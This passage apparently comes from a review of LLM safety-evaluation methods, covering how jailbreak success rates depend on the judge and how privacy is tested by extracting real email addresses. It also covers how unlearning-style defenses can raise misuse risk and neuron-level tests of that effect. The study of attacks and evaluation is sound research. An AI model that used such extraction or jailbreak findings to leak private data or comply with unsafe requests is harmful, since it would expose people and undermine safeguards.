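| Method of judging | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in at least one answer | 100% |
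| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring refusal, specificity and convincingness | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. The keyword method tests only whether an answer avoids certain phrases, so incoherent text passes. The Qwen3 judge checks for a specific and convincing answer. In the paper's main experiment, one attack method had a success rate of 96.0% with keywords and 2.7% with Qwen3. The researchers reviewed 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it.

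No judge was always the strictest. For another attack method, the success rate was 0% according to the trained classifier and 37.3% according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge against independent labels, and their manual review followed no written criteria, so the true rate is unknown. They also ran the full experiment only once and claim no statistical significance.

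Repeated attempts also magnify judge errors. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 answers each, if the errors were independent. If a defense changed the model's style and raised the false-positive rate to 2%, the judge would wrongly count 63.6% (own calculation). Validating the judge on single responses is therefore not enough when the score depends on the best of many responses. The evaluator should also have people check a sample of the requests that the judge counts as successes.

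### Direct questions and extraction tests

Two accurate metrics can disagree because they measure different behavior. CrossRiskEval tests privacy both by asking directly for private information and by trying to extract real email addresses. For Mistral_SU, a publicly released model defended with Safe Unlearning, the direct questions showed no change in risk, but the extraction test showed a 60.1% increase.

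The underlying scores explain part of the contrast. The base and defended models both refused every direct question, so both scored 0.000. In the extraction test, the share of correct addresses rose from 33.8% for the base model to 54.1% for the defended model. A developer who used only direct questions would have concluded that the privacy risk was unchanged.

Meng, Cong and colleagues call the direct questions a weak test and the extraction test a stronger one. They found a similar contrast for fairness in the same model, which still refused every question that invited stereotypes but agreed with stereotyped statements much more often. They also cite Safe Unlearning on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where the score for direct privacy questions fell by 31.4% and leakage rose by 13.0%. That example is less convincing because the rise in leakage is small compared with its variation between runs.

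Direct questions are sometimes more sensitive than the extraction test. Task Vector raised the share of direct privacy questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not refuse from 46.2% to 77.7%, while leakage in the extraction test barely changed, from 42.9% to 42.7%. Evaluators need both tests and should report them separately, because an average could hide a rise in either.

A rise in extracted addresses also doesn't prove that the model has memorized more of them. Safe Unlearning trains on harmful questions, not on the Enron emails, so it probably didn't cause the model to memorize more addresses. The defended model may have become more likely to complete the prompt, or better at guessing addresses from a person's name. The evaluator could estimate the share of correct guesses by separately scoring addresses that don't follow the company's usual naming pattern.

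### Would ordinary training have had the same effect?

Once the metric has passed these checks, the evaluator can ask what caused the change. Most defenses involve further training, which can change a model's behavior regardless of the training data. A control for this effect is a copy of the base model that receives similar training without the defense.

Meng, Cong and colleagues made four controls by fine-tuning base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each control matched its defense in learning rate, number of training steps, batch size and, broadly, which parameters training could change.

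| Defense and base model | Risk metric | Change with defense | Change with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Vector, Gemma-2-2B-it | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |
| Unbias, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| NPO, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Unbias, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |

In the two cases where the control also raised the risk, it did so by about a third as much as the defense. For example, Task Vector raised misuse on Gemma-2-2B-it from 19.0% to 29.7%, and the control raised it to about 22.8%. If ordinary training raised misuse equally in both models, the remaining 6.9 points come from something specific to the defense (own calculation). In the other two cases, the control lowered the risk, so mathematics training cannot explain the rise under the defense.

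#### What four selected cases can show

The controls are good evidence that a matched amount of mathematics training does not reproduce these four increases. They provide little evidence about the study's other significant increases, because the authors chose these four cases after seeing that the defense had raised the risk. Choosing cases this way favors large estimates for the defenses but not for the controls. If a defense and its control were equally likely to produce the larger rise, the defense would show the larger rise in all four cases one time in 16 without this selection, and more often with it.

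The paper reports no standard deviations for the controls and doesn't mention repeating the training. A second control trained with a different seed might have given a noticeably different result, especially for small changes such as −5.8%.

Mathematics problems are also only one kind of ordinary training data. In the repeated-training experiments described earlier, Fraser and colleagues found that two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions made models substantially more likely to fulfill unsafe requests. A control trained on such data might reproduce more of the rise in misuse. Meng, Cong and colleagues accept that their controls cannot rule out all generic effects of changing a model.

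Even a perfect comparison with mathematics training, the control, would not show that forgetting, the defense's intended mechanism, caused the rise in misuse. NPO also differs from the control in its training text, its objective and probably how much it changes the model. Any of these differences could have raised misuse, whether or not the model forgot what NPO was meant to remove.

#### A full set of controls

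A stronger study would make controls for all 18 defended models that the authors trained, including those where risks fell, and score them on every metric. With five training runs for each defense and each control, that would take 180 runs. It would also need several kinds of control, because each rules out a different explanation:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general conversations | Any further training weakens existing safeguards |
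| The same training text with the intended signal removed, such as DPO with the preferred answer chosen at random | The text caused the change, not the lesson it was meant to teach |
| Unlearning of unrelated text with the same objective | Unlearning anything has this effect |
| A random parameter change of the same size | Any disturbance this large has this effect |
| The defense at several strengths | The side effect does not grow with the defense |

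The evaluator should test the difference between the defended model and its control directly. If the change is significant for the defense but not for the control, that does not show that the two changes differ, since the control may have had noisier scores. As with any claim about training, each training run counts as one observation.

### Testing a proposed mechanism

Another way to study the cause is to intervene inside the model. Meng, Cong and colleagues looked for neurons, individual units of the model's computation, that affected both the target risk and another risk. For NPO and misuse on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they found 83 neurons whose activation had opposite effects on the two risks.

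They then restored those 83 neurons to their base-model activations while the defended model processed harmful requests. As a stand-in for misuse, they measured the probability that the model's next word would be "Sure". It was 0.238 in the base model and 0.309 after NPO. Restoring the neurons lowered it to 0.241, reversing 95% of the rise. Restoring other neurons, matched by layer and typical activation, had almost no effect, so the reversal depended on which neurons they restored.

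The study also repeated the NPO training with the parameters of the 83 neurons frozen. Misuse rose from 37.1% in the base model to 50.2% after ordinary NPO, but only to 41.9% with the neurons frozen, so freezing removed 63% of the rise. The frozen version still met the study's criterion for reducing the target risk. Across five selected cases, freezing removed between 35% and 196% of the rise.

These experiments support the claim that the neurons contribute to the side effects, which the paper describes as only one possible pathway. The freezing experiment is weaker evidence than the restoration experiment because the paper reports no comparison with freezing the same number of other neurons. The 196% figure also means that the risk fell below its baseline, so in that case freezing did more than prevent the side effect. A control that freezes other neurons, repeated over several training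 runs, would show whether protecting these particular neurons matters or whether any similar restriction on training would work as well.
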